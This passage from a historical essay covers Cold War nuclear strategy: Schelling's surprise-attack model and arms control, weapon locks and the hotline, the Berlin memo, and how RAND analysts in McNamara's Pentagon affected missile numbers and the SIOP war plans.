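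The charge of false precision applies less to Wohlstetter. He used figures that engineers can test, such as how often a missile fails or how far it lands from its target, and he declined to estimate the odds of a Soviet attack. He also warned readers about bad numbers, noting that the estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 to $2 million in eight years. The main exception was his use of Soviet losses in the Second World War.

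Blackett also lacked information. In a 1956 book he doubted that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Two years later Wohlstetter pointed out that this was wrong, and that the error undermined Blackett's grounds for confidence in the nuclear balance. But Blackett was the better judge of what the small Soviet missile force might mean. In 1962 he argued that its size made sense if Soviet planners wanted to be able to retaliate and did not intend to strike first.

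Green also attacked the assumption of rationality. Deterrence, he wrote, required most decision-makers in every major nuclear power to behave sensibly most of the time, despite bad information and the pressures of the Cold War. Wohlstetter had already conceded that deterrence was "aimed at a rational enemy" and could not prevent every accident or miscalculation. Wohlstetter's larger mistake was to imagine a Soviet planner who studied American weaknesses as closely as he did and had the weapons to exploit them. Kahn's argument required people to be rational at more points, since leaders would have to bargain while cities burned and the survivors would then have to go back to work.

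Finally, the critics charged that technical language concealed choices about values. Kahn measured recovery in economic output, so a country would look recovered once its factories were busy again, even if it had become a dictatorship or most families had lost a child. Green noted that Kahn's descriptions of nuclear war could support a desperate search for disarmament as easily as a large civil defense program. Rapoport thought there was a deeper problem, because strategists who assumed the enemy was hostile could not find out whether trust was possible.

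Wohlstetter took lasting hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union for granted. But he discussed disarmament openly and based his caution on a premise that readers could see and dispute. He argued that if both sides kept only a few vulnerable weapons, a government that secretly hid a few more could gain a decisive advantage.

Some of the criticism of Wohlstetter and Kahn was misplaced. Green spent much of his essay on the weaknesses of game theory, including that it requires a numerical value for every outcome. That was a reasonable complaint about other strategists, but neither Wohlstetter's six hurdles nor Kahn's table came from solving a game. Newman's accusation that Kahn was justifying mass murder was unfair, since Kahn wanted fewer people to die.

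Green believed that, apart from classified facts, nothing in the debate over nuclear strategy was beyond "any competent intellectual." This is a good argument for hearing outsiders, including those who now appeal to Kahn when they write about AI, and also an argument against treating them as experts whose conclusions the public has to accept. But the classified facts were a large exception, and in 1960 even people with access to them did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

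## Thomas Schelling, accidental war and arms control

Thomas Schelling studied how two governments that both preferred peace could still end up in a nuclear war, and what they could do together to prevent it. This problem depended less on secret information than the ones Wohlstetter and Kahn worked on. Schelling's answers are probably the best evidence that outsiders improved nuclear policy. But he also advised President Kennedy to prepare to use nuclear weapons as a form of bargaining, and Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, argues that this advice conflicted with his work on preventing war.

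### How fear can start a war

In *Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) argues that no government fully controls its decisions in a crisis. Its actions may depend on who happens to be in the room, which studies are ready, or how someone with delegated authority reads an ambiguous warning. Two governments may also commit themselves to positions from which neither can safely back down.

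These weaknesses are much more dangerous if attacking first brings an advantage. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. His example was a homeowner with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

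A model simpler than Schelling's shows when this fear is strong enough to start a war. Suppose a government would suffer harm F from enemy retaliation if it struck first, and a greater harm S if the enemy struck first. If the government thinks the enemy will attack with probability p, its expected harm from waiting is p × S. Striking first therefore has a lower expected harm if p is greater than F/S.

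Suppose a government's loss is S = 100 if the enemy strikes first, and F if it strikes first itself. If its first strike would destroy much of the enemy's force, F might be only 60, and the government should strike once it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60% likely. If the enemy's weapons are well protected, retaliation might raise F to 95, and the threshold rises to 95%. If a crisis leads both governments to put the chance of attack at 70%, both strike when F is 60, but both wait when F is 95. In the second case, each can see that the other has little reason to attack, so both should become less afraid.

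A government has an interest in the safety of its enemy's weapons as well as its own, though few people in the 1950s found this obvious.

### What Schelling's own model showed

Schelling gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He also supposed that each side might attack without good reason, through irrationality or by mistake, and that both sides knew how likely this was.

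| Chance of an unjustified attack by each side | Value to each side if both choose to wait | Value to a side that attacks while the other chooses to wait |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.10 |

At 20%, both sides do better to wait. At 80%, each prefers to attack, although both would do slightly better under a binding agreement to wait. If only one side is that unreliable, its opponent attacks to forestall it, and the unreliable side, knowing this, attacks too.

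Schelling set out to find a spiral in which a small temptation to attack grew through successive rounds of "he thinks we think he'll attack," but his model did not produce one. If both sides calculated calmly and knew the basic risks, either those risks were already large enough to make one side strike or neither side struck. If a successful surprise was worth h, the threshold for striking was a risk of 1 − h, or 50% in this example.

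In the model, if a government values victory more than peace, with h at 1.5, attacking always looks better than waiting. But if an attempt at surprise works only 40% of the time, its expected value falls to 0.6, and the government should wait as long as the chance of an unjustified enemy attack is below 40%. Schelling concluded that a country could gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise an enemy.

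Each side's fear could still increase the other's if people were nervous, or if a group decided by vote and its members had different thresholds for attacking. Warning systems created a similar problem. Operators may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or vice versa, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of attack may order its forces to respond to weaker evidence. This makes a false alarm more likely to start a war, so the enemy has more to fear and may do the same.

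Both countries might be safer if they waited for better evidence of an attack, but neither could check how long the other would wait. Schelling therefore suggested agreements on things governments could observe, such as forces with little capacity for surprise attack. A rich country might even pay to improve its rival's warning system.

### Strategic stability

Schelling called a nuclear balance stable when neither side could use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to retaliate. He compared an unstable balance to a gunfight in the Old West, where either man could kill the other but the faster one might survive. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first.

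Schelling came to the unpleasant conclusion that weapons accurate enough to destroy missiles were more dangerous than weapons that could hit only cities, because only the accurate ones gave their owner a reason to strike first. He recognized that protecting retaliatory weapons might conflict with abolishing them, and that stability might mean accepting mutual deterrence because nothing better was available.

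Wohlstetter had influenced Schelling, and Gavin notes that historians disagree about whether Brodie, Wohlstetter or Schelling had the idea first. Schelling quoted a December 1957 speech in which General Groves, the former head of the bomb project, said that American reluctance to strike first was a military disadvantage but also helped prevent war. Schelling's contribution was to explain the conditions under which this was true and turn them into a program for negotiation.

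The program appealed to people who disliked disarmament. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, an essay from 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that cooperating with an enemy against surprise attack was compatible with a strong military policy and might eventually win the armed services' support. A government could negotiate limits without trusting the other side's intentions, as long as both sides wanted to avoid an unintended war.

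"Stability" soon became a standard for judging almost every weapon, although, as Gavin notes, its supporters never agreed on a definition. In 2013 Schelling defended the concept as "sensible, simple, and effective," and said that everyone at the time had known what it meant. His own definition was clear enough to use, but problems arose when others stretched the word to cover peaceful relations in general.

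### Locks, a hotline and a treaty

Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, studied the more immediate danger of a weapon going off by accident or without authorization. Iklé (1958), in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, proposed putting locks on weapons and making more use of sensors that would prevent a warhead from firing unless it had passed through the conditions of a real launch or drop. Engineers fitted such sensors to existing weapons between 1959 and 1961.

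The locks came into use by a different route. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was worried about American weapons in the hands of NATO allies, so he took an early version of a coded switch to a closed hearing of Congress's atomic energy committee. Two people had to enter a four-digit code, and neither knew all of it. In June 1962, Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962) committed the government to buying such devices for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use it. The order did not cover the bombers and missiles that Strategic Air Command kept in the United States.

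Iklé described the locks more than three years before Kennedy ordered them, so RAND deserves some credit. But weapons engineers had to make them work, and Congress worried at least as much about allied custody of the weapons as about accidents. The locks are better evidence that an outsider could identify a neglected danger than that RAND alone persuaded the government to deal with it.

Schelling also shares credit for the hotline between Washington and Moscow. In 1961 he led a government panel on war by accident, miscalculation or surprise attack. He and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, were early supporters of a direct link, and Gorkin campaigned for one in public. Little happened until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the American government needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a teletype link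 in June 1963.

In the model, a hotline helps by lowering each side's estimate of the chance that the other will attack, provided the messages are believable. President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow this way during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, Johnson told Moscow that the carrier aircraft flying toward the ship were going only to investigate.

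Schelling had the most direct influence on arms control as a field. In 1960 he set up a Harvard–MIT study group whose discussions contributed to *Strategy and Arms Control*, which he wrote with the political scientist Morton Halperin. They argued that both superpowers were "to some extent trapped by our military technology." According to Gavin, copies reached many members of the Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration. Gavin also recalls in the Texas National Security Review interview that Henry Kissinger, who took part in the group, called it the most interesting he had attended in a lifetime of such meetings. As national security adviser, Kissinger later helped negotiate the first major limits on strategic weapons.

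The political scientist Emanuel Adler explained this influence more broadly in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*, as the work of an "epistemic community," a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. Strategists and scientists in the United States developed the theory of arms control, and the Kennedy administration adopted parts of it and hired some of them. Meetings with Soviet scientists and official negotiations then helped carry the ideas to Moscow.

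For Adler, the most important result was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defenses against long-range missiles. Such defenses can make a first strike more attractive, because an attacker that had destroyed most of the enemy's missiles might hope to shoot down the few that survived. In the model, a defense that reduced F from 95 to 60 would lower the threshold for striking from 95% to 60%. The treaty allowed each side only two defended sites, and in 1974 the governments reduced this to one.

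Adler's account fits the sequence of events well, but the sequence alone cannot show why the Soviet Union agreed. Soviet leaders at first found the argument against defenses bizarre. They may have come to accept it, or feared that the Americans would build a better system. President Nixon did not believe the theory. Gavin reports that Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and thought it brought political advantages, but accepts that the idea of stability "arguably" supplied the treaty's intellectual foundation. The experts had provided terms on which the two governments could agree even though their leaders had other motives.

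### The Berlin memo

West Berlin was about 100 miles inside East Germany, surrounded by much larger Soviet and East German forces. In the summer of 1961 Kennedy had to consider what he would do if they cut the city off. Schelling sent him a memo dated July 5. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the defense official Paul Nitze, the memo recommended sending a small force along the highway to Berlin and, if it met resistance, using nuclear weapons selectively while offering signs of restraint.

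Schelling reasoned that the Soviet Union would not believe an early threat of all-out nuclear war, but that the United States would find it hard to stop fighting after losing a conventional battle. He thought using nuclear weapons to win on the battlefield would not help much, because the fighting would either pause or grow into general war. He therefore wanted to use them to make Soviet leaders fear what might happen next, in what he called "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining." The strikes would matter more for the message they sent than for the targets they hit. Gavin reads the memo as including a possible demonstration strike on Soviet territory.

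Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, noted that the memo had made a "deep impression" on the president. The surviving evidence therefore suggests that Kennedy was not appalled by this advice, although Gavin has imagined that he was. In October the White House (1961) wrote to General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, asking for "a sequence of graduated responses" and for detailed procedures for "selective nuclear attacks." The letter did not mention Schelling, and other officials had been considering similar options, so it does not show that Schelling changed the plan.

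Nitze had helped draft that plan but objected to its limited nuclear steps. When Kennedy asked on October 10 whether those steps could avoid leading to general war, Nitze replied that they would greatly increase the Soviet temptation to launch a strategic strike. In a 1983 interview that Gavin quotes, Nitze called a limited nuclear exchange "a mug's game." If the Americans used three weapons, he said, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would answer with twelve. Eventually somebody would decide it was sensible to strike first with everything.

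Nitze's objection was strong, and Schelling's own theory helps explain why. In that theory, a hotline or a secure force is useful because it reduces the fear of attack. A nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, even one meant as a signal, would have made Soviet leaders think a larger attack was much more likely, and they could easily have mistaken it for the beginning of a full attack. But Nitze's alternative was frightening too. He told Kennedy that if the United States was moving toward nuclear use, it should seriously consider a large first strike, after which it could "in some real sense be victorious." That advice depended on an accurate estimate of how many Soviet weapons would survive.

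Events never tested either recommendation. Khrushchev dropped his deadline for a settlement on October 17.

### Can stability and risk-taking fit together?

Gavin sees the memo as part of a deeper contradiction. In *Strategy and Arms Control*, Schelling wanted governments to reduce uncertainty and accept that each could destroy the other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* and his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he recommended using uncertainty to pressure an opponent. This approach influenced the bombing of North Vietnam. Gavin quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg's observation that the leading strategists were often drawn to both approaches at once, despite the obvious conflict between them.

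Schelling argued that a government cannot credibly threaten to commit suicide over a distant city, but it can enter a confrontation that might get out of control even if neither side chooses war. He thought American troops in Europe mattered because they created a risk of nuclear war somewhere between zero and certainty, whereas they were usually described as a trip wire that either would or would not set one off. If the Soviet Union's losses in a general war would be 1,000 times what West Berlin was worth to it, even a 1% chance of such a war would outweigh the value of taking the city.

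On this view, secure forces reduce the background danger of war, while a confrontation creates a limited risk for a particular purpose. The two ideas are logically compatible but difficult to apply together. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Gavin describes as sympathetic to Schelling, pointed out that Schelling called for reassuring the adversary in his writing on arms control but warned against looking weak in his writing on deterrence. Kennedy needed to know whether failing to reassure the Soviets or looking weak was more dangerous in Berlin, and he could not determine that from the theory.

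Leaders have also been less willing to gamble than Schelling's examples suggest. In the Texas National Security Review interview, Gavin says Nixon is the only president he has found who was really willing to manipulate nuclear risk, and that even Nixon eventually backed off. Soviet records suggest that Moscow did not understand the message the United States intended to send when it raised its nuclear alert level during the 1973 Middle East war.

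### Pearl Harbor and July 1914

Gavin also argues that Schelling and his colleagues based their fears on bad history. They treated Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor as an example of an attack without warning. But the United States had demanded that Japan leave China, give up its gains in Southeast Asia and abandon its alliance with Germany and Italy. Both governments knew that this made war very likely. Only the location really surprised American officials, who had thought an attack on the Philippines more likely.

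The strategists' other main example was the First World War. They were persuaded that military timetables had pushed governments in July 1914 into a war that none of them wanted. Most historians now think that leaders made deliberate political choices, though they misjudged the risks. Gavin makes a similar argument about arms races, pointing out that intense naval competition between Britain and France in the mid-nineteenth century did not lead to war. If political disputes cause wars, arms control will not remove the main danger.

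This is a serious criticism of anyone who thinks technology alone causes wars, but a weaker one of the model of surprise attack. The model shows how incentives to strike can make a crisis worse, not how often this has happened. Governments in 1914 needed days or weeks to mobilize, while missiles can arrive within about half an hour. RAND also produced one of the best early studies of Pearl Harbor, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), in which the RAND historian Roberta Wohlstetter showed that officials had many signs of coming war but failed to distinguish them from misleading information. Schelling wrote the foreword, so he knew by 1962 at the latest that the attack had not come without warning.

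False alarms were also a real danger. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no attack, and stood down. Nobody can prove that they would have acted differently if American forces had been more vulnerable, but a country that can still retaliate after being attacked has a better reason to wait and check.

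### Stability, allies and the spread of nuclear weapons

Gavin also questions how much effort stability requires. If nuclear weapons make war irrational almost automatically, governments do not need complicated treaties to preserve the balance. Few American experts expected the Soviet missile defense around Moscow to work, so Washington might have done better to let the Soviet Union waste money on it. After 1972 both sides turned to better weapons, and the United States invested heavily in accurate missiles that could threaten Soviet forces. Relations between the superpowers also got worse. Gavin contrasts this with 1963, when they eased tensions in Europe even though the United States still had a large nuclear advantage.

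Supporters of arms control can reasonably answer that the ABM Treaty was meant to limit missile defenses, and did so until the United States withdrew in 2002. Schelling's theory also gave reasons against the accurate weapons that both sides later built. But if governments accepted the theory only when it suited them, it deserves less credit for keeping the peace.

Gavin's strongest argument concerns America's allies. In the Texas National Security Review interview, he describes four ways Washington could have dealt with the Soviet army after the Korean War began. It could have left Europe, sent perhaps 90 divisions to West Germany, let the West Germans build nuclear weapons, or promised to defend them with American ones. Washington considered only the last acceptable. West Germans did not want the weapons to explode on their soil, so American plans relied on hitting Soviet-bloc forces early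 and farther east. That required many weapons that could destroy military targets, along with a willingness to use them first.

These forces and plans were destabilizing under Schelling's theory. But if the United States had fully accepted that the Soviet Union could destroy it, West Germans might have doubted its promise to defend them and wanted their own bomb, which Soviet leaders were determined to prevent. By 1963 the superpowers had reached a largely unwritten bargain over Germany, whose status Schelling's model did not cover. The United States would keep West Germany from acquiring an independent nuclear force, and the Soviet Union would stop pressing its demands on West Berlin.

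The threat that leaves something to chance was a partial answer, because it offered a way to protect allies without the ability to win a nuclear war. The United States also managed to pursue both goals to some extent, signing a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and the ABM Treaty in 1972. Gavin concedes that Schelling helped both superpowers recognize a shared interest in limiting their competition, and he thinks the United States and China could find a similar interest in controlling AI. He wants them to start with what each government wants and fears, which Schelling's model did not cover.

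## RAND analysts in McNamara's Pentagon and the nuclear war plan

Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, gave several of RAND's civilians official power in 1961. Hitch took charge of the Pentagon's budget, Enthoven worked under him, and others came as consultants. Until then the Air Force could turn down RAND's advice, as it had with Paxson's bomber. Over the next few years the civilians helped limit how many missiles the United States bought, but had much less effect on how the military planned to use them.

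### The plan they inherited

Military professionals wrote the existing war plan, so it is a fair baseline for judging the civilians who tried to change it. In the late 1950s, Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific each planned their own nuclear attacks, often on the same targets. In 1960 the Eisenhower administration ordered a single plan. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, directed the staff that wrote it, most of whom were SAC officers. The plan, called the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62), took effect in April 1961.

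Officers briefed Kennedy on the plan that September. According to their text, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), planners had reduced a list of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations. One bomb could often destroy several neighboring installations, so the plan needed only 1,060 aim points. The United States could launch 1,685 weapons almost at once, or 3,267 with at least 14 hours to prepare. The plan's fourteen options differed in preparation time and in the number of weapons ready to launch, but they did not let the president choose what kind of war to fight. The officers told Kennedy that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole."

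A Joint Chiefs report from June 1961 estimated that the full attack would kill about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people and 104 million people in China (Burr, 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). China was a target even if it stayed out of the war. Yet a U.S. first strike would severely damage only about 42% of the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces.

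Some of this destruction came from planners assigning extra weapons to a target in case some failed to arrive. Suppose each weapon has a 60% chance of reaching its target. Two weapons give an 84% chance that at least one arrives. Raising that chance to 97% takes four weapons, and on average more than two of them will explode on a target that needed one. Eisenhower had approved a minimum assurance of 75%. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cites evidence from the historian David Alan Rosenberg that the planners sought as much as 97% for the first 200 aim points. Nobody at the Pentagon had the authority to decide whether the plan needed so many weapons, so the staff assigned every weapon the services gave it.

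The civilians had allies among the many officers who disliked the result, but SAC controlled the drafting. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) describes complaints from the Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific about excessive destruction and fallout on friendly countries. Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy on the planning staff, later recalled that SAC's people "never seemed to be satisfied that to kill once was enough." In 1949, a panel under an Air Force general, H. R. Harmon, had already concluded that dropping 133 atomic bombs as planned would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

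The officers who briefed Kennedy gave some good reasons for keeping the plan simple. A Soviet attack might wreck the communications needed for complicated choices and destroy weapons the United States had held back. About 800 of the aim points were military, but many were close to cities, so Soviet leaders might not notice that the Americans were trying to spare civilians. Fallout would kill many millions in any case. These are serious objections to relying on a carefully limited nuclear war, but much weaker reasons for having no prepared alternative, or for killing 100 million Chinese people in a war China's government had not joined.

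### Ellsberg's questions

Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND in 1959. He had spent three years in the Marine Corps (Norris 2018, *Daniel Ellsberg's Essential Truths About Our Nuclear Age*), so he was not quite an outsider in the sense used here. On loan to a Navy study group, he visited command posts across the Pacific to find out who could order the use of nuclear weapons.

Eisenhower had secretly authorized senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president. Ellsberg (2009), in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, recalls discovering that the Pacific commander had passed this authority further down. Communications between Washington and Hawaii, or between Hawaii and the western Pacific, failed about once a day. Ellsberg reported this to Bundy in January 1961.

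That spring Ellsberg drafted a question for the White House to send to the Joint Chiefs in Kennedy's name, asking how many people the plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China. Air Force planners had told him that nobody had worked it out. He hoped the Joint Chiefs would be embarrassed to have no answer, which would help McNamara demand changes, but they replied promptly. By Ellsberg's account, they expected 275 million deaths at first and 325 million within six months. A second reply, covering other countries and fallout, raised the total to roughly 600 million.

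Ellsberg published these figures from memory decades later. They are considerably higher than those in the June 1961 report, which total 212 million deaths for the Soviet Union and China. He also remembered an estimate of about 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, which is hard to reconcile with the June report's figure of about 2.6 million for Poland. But the planners' numbers were probably too low, since they left out deaths from fire. By any of these estimates, the plan would have killed more people than the Second World War did.

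Ellsberg had more effect as a drafter. In May 1961 the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, sent the Joint Chiefs a memo Ellsberg had written calling for selective attacks and reserve forces. Both appeared in the guidance for the next war plan. His warning about delegated authority accomplished less, because Kennedy left Eisenhower's arrangements in place. Until October 1968, commanders had instructions to make a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the country was attacked and the president was dead or missing, even if the attack was accidental or conventional. Johnson changed the instructions after his advisers, including all the Joint Chiefs, agreed that the instructions were dangerous.

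### Kaufmann and "no cities"

William Kaufmann was a political scientist who had learned nuclear strategy from Brodie before moving to RAND. *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018) discusses a 1954 essay in which Kaufmann argued that a threat will deter an enemy only if the enemy believes that the United States can act, that the harm to the enemy would outweigh what it hoped to gain, and that the United States would really go through with it. Kaufmann thought the Eisenhower administration's threat of massive retaliation was not believable, partly because the Americans had not used nuclear weapons in Korea.

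Enthoven and Hitch arranged for Kaufmann to brief McNamara on February 10, 1961, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Kaufmann and his colleagues favored a strategy in which the United States would attack Soviet military forces but spare Soviet cities at first, keeping enough protected missiles to destroy the cities later. Soviet leaders would then have a reason to spare American cities and something left to lose if they kept fighting.

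Much of Kaufmann's briefing was familiar. LeMay had argued in the 1950s that the United States could best deter or win a war by being able to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces. Brodie had proposed sparing cities when he reviewed the Air Force's targets. Kaufmann combined the two ideas and presented them to an official who could act on them.

McNamara used counterforce to justify his first long-range missile program. In his September 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, he rejected "minimum deterrence," meaning a force that could destroy Soviet cities but not strike back at Soviet military forces. The Navy's Polaris submarines could have supplied such a force. He also rejected the "full first strike capability" that the Air Force wanted, as very expensive and almost certainly impossible. Burr thinks Air Force ideas influenced the decision against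 minimum deterrence. So the civilians were partly choosing between doctrines that the services had supplied.

McNamara explained the new strategy to NATO ministers at a secret meeting in Athens in May 1962, then publicly at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor on June 9. In *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (1962), he said that if the Soviet Union attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, the United States should seek the "destruction of the enemy's military forces" and spare civilians.

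### Why McNamara retreated

By the end of 1962 McNamara was abandoning the policy. Shapley (1993) writes in *Promise and Power* that he had been backing away "practically since he first articulated it." The British and French governments were furious because they thought Washington was trying to eliminate their independent nuclear forces. The strategy did give Washington a reason to want control of those forces. If British bombers destroyed Moscow while the Americans were trying to spare it, Soviet leaders would have little reason to keep sparing New York.

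The strategy was also open to Schelling's objection that weapons able to destroy missiles reward striking first. The Soviet Union therefore had reason to see the strategy as preparation for an American attack. McNamara spoke of retaliation, but the American war plan also included a preemptive attack. Many years later, Soviet generals told interviewers that they had consistently feared an American first strike in a crisis.

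American civilians also considered a surprise attack. In September 1961 Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on Bundy's staff, proposed planning a limited one on Soviet nuclear forces in case the Berlin crisis turned violent. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001) explains that Kaysen wanted to give Kennedy an option that would kill fewer people than SIOP-62. The Joint Chiefs did not adopt the idea. Kaysen's proposal shows how a search for less destructive plans could make starting a nuclear war look more acceptable, which is a serious argument against flexible options. Earlier that year, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, the White House had found that a draft policy paper from Nitze's office did not deal adequately with the problems with counterforce.

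Counterforce was also hard to budget for, because every new Soviet missile site gave the Air Force a reason to ask for more American missiles. McNamara recommended 900 Minuteman missiles in silos by 1967, while the Air Force wanted 2,300. He told Kennedy that the services' proposals would cost about $10 billion more over five years and add very little destruction.

McNamara's own estimates only partly supported this claim. In the middle case for 1967, his force and the larger one the services wanted would each destroy 79% of the industrial floor space in large Soviet cities. But in the middle case for 1965, his force would destroy 45% of the unprotected Soviet ICBM sites, and the services' force would destroy 88%. Hardened silos weakened the case for counterforce itself, because by 1967 McNamara's force would destroy only 7% of the missiles in them and the services' force only 25%. As the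 Soviet Union protected its missiles, neither budget would make American cities much safer.

### How much destruction was enough?

In September 1963 McNamara told General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that deterrence required enough weapons to destroy the Soviet Union "as a viable society." He defined this as killing 30% of its population and destroying 50% of its industry. The Pentagon soon used the term "assured destruction" for the requirement that American forces be able to do this much damage after a Soviet attack. *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation* (McNamara 1964), a December memo to President Johnson, set the figures at 25% of the population, or 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of industry. In the memo, available at the National Security Archive, McNamara conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction was needed.

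Nobody had evidence about how many deaths would deter Soviet leaders, but the analysts could calculate when additional bombs would stop adding much damage. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith later published such estimates, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* summarizes. They estimated that 200 megatons delivered to Soviet targets would kill 21% of the population and destroy 72% of industrial capacity. Beyond that point, the additional damage fell sharply relative to the cost. This was a sensible reason to stop buying weapons, but it did not show that threatening this much damage would deter anyone or that a smaller threat would fail.

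The 1963 criteria may also have followed from the force McNamara already wanted. Kaysen sent Bundy a critique of the Pentagon's plans that October, which the State Department has published. It includes these estimates of what American retaliation could do in 1969, depending on the number of Minuteman missiles:

| Minuteman missiles | Soviet deaths, expected case | Soviet deaths, pessimistic case | Industry destroyed, expected case | Industry destroyed, pessimistic case |
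|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 47% | 17% | 57% | 30% |
| 600 | 59% | 18% | 70% | 32% |
| 950 | 68% | 25% | 82% | 45% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 30% | 88% | 51% |
| 1,400 | 73% | 33% | 90% | 55% |

McNamara was then proposing 1,200 missiles. In the pessimistic case, a force of that size would kill 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 51% of industry, almost exactly the standard he gave Taylor. The match raises the suspicion that he chose the standard to fit the force, though it does not prove it. In the expected case, submarines and other weapons would meet the standard without any Minuteman missiles.

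The choice therefore depended on how much to spend on protection against very bad luck. Kaysen pointed out that the pessimistic case required six things to all go wrong. Even if each was as likely as the expected outcome, the chance of all six was one-half to the sixth power, or 1 in 64. He thought the same arguments could justify 950 missiles, which would save about a billion dollars over five years.

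Kaysen also noticed that the Pentagon changed its reasons for the missile program more readily than the number of missiles it proposed. It justified the program by counterforce in 1961, by limiting damage to the United States in 1962, and by assured destruction in 1963. In those years it proposed totals of 1,987, 2,163 and 1,972 land-based and submarine missiles. Kaysen expected Enthoven to answer his criticism by changing the rationale again without changing the numbers.

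McNamara eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes Bundy's later judgment that McNamara picked a number Congress would find "acceptably large" and could not have shown that it was strategically necessary. By Bundy's account, the Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. McNamara could use systems analysis to publicly justify a much smaller force, though the analysis had not established the right size. This was real influence, but the missile count overstates how well it lasted, because engineers soon found ways to put several warheads on each missile. By 1970, a State Department official expected the Minuteman and Poseidon forces to carry more than 7,000 warheads by 1976.

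### What changed in the war plan

McNamara used assured destruction to decide how many weapons to buy. He did not tell planners to aim only at cities, and they continued to give military targets high priority. Critics later called the resulting balance "mutual assured destruction." In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, General Russell Dougherty, a former head of SAC, doubts that it was "ever a military-espoused doctrine."

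The civilians had their best chance to change the targeting itself with SIOP-63, which took effect in August 1962. Power wanted to keep the existing guidance, but the Joint Chiefs gave McNamara much of what he had requested. The new plan had five main attack options, two of which avoided cities, and planners could vary them to produce up to 4,000 courses of action. But the guidance still required a 90% expectation of severe damage to Soviet nuclear sites, which meant assigning several weapons to each aim point. If the president ordered attacks on cities, the goal was significant damage to 70% of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities.

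The planning staff doubted that the new options would work. SAC's historians recorded its objection that nobody could know whether Soviet leaders would show similar restraint, and they warned that the communications needed for a controlled war would probably not survive. Burr concludes that SIOP-63 gave Kennedy and McNamara more choices but not the flexibility they thought they needed. McNamara did not press for another major revision, and the overkill that had worried him remained.

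The idea of limited attacks long outlasted McNamara's interest in it. President Nixon asked the Pentagon for smaller options. In 1974 his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, who had also worked at RAND, ordered planners to develop them. At a congressional hearing soon afterward, American policy was described as moving from assured destruction to "flexible response, or limited nuclear war." But the new SIOP of 1976 contained no limited strikes.

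President Carter tried again in 1980, with a directive that called for options to withhold attacks on some targets. Burr reports that the commanders followed the resulting guidance "loosely at best." Attacks meant to spare cities would have destroyed them, and civilian officials took years to find out. Those officials gained some control over the planning in the mid-1980s, but did not review the whole plan thoroughly until after the Cold War.

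Scholars disagree about how much influence the civilians had. Li argues that they "fundamentally reshaped Pentagon's policy-making," while the political scientist Michael Desch considers their influence mostly indirect. His book *Cult of the Irrelevant*, which Jackson discusses in an essay in *Book Review Roundtable*, contends that security scholars have since become increasingly unhelpful to policymakers. Li's claim fits the budget better, since McNamara's office refused to give the Air Force more than a thousand missiles. Desch's view fits the war plan better, since civilians supplied terms such as "limited options" but did not control how the planners used them.

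Admiral Gerald Miller, a former deputy director of the planning staff, thought this was how nuclear strategy normally worked. "It is in the implementation that the true strategy evolves," he wrote in a passage that Norris quotes. Kaufmann put his ideas before the secretary of defense in one briefing, but to make sure that a "no cities" attack would spare cities, McNamara would have needed people at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska with the authority to check the aim points.

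## Coercive bombing in Vietnam

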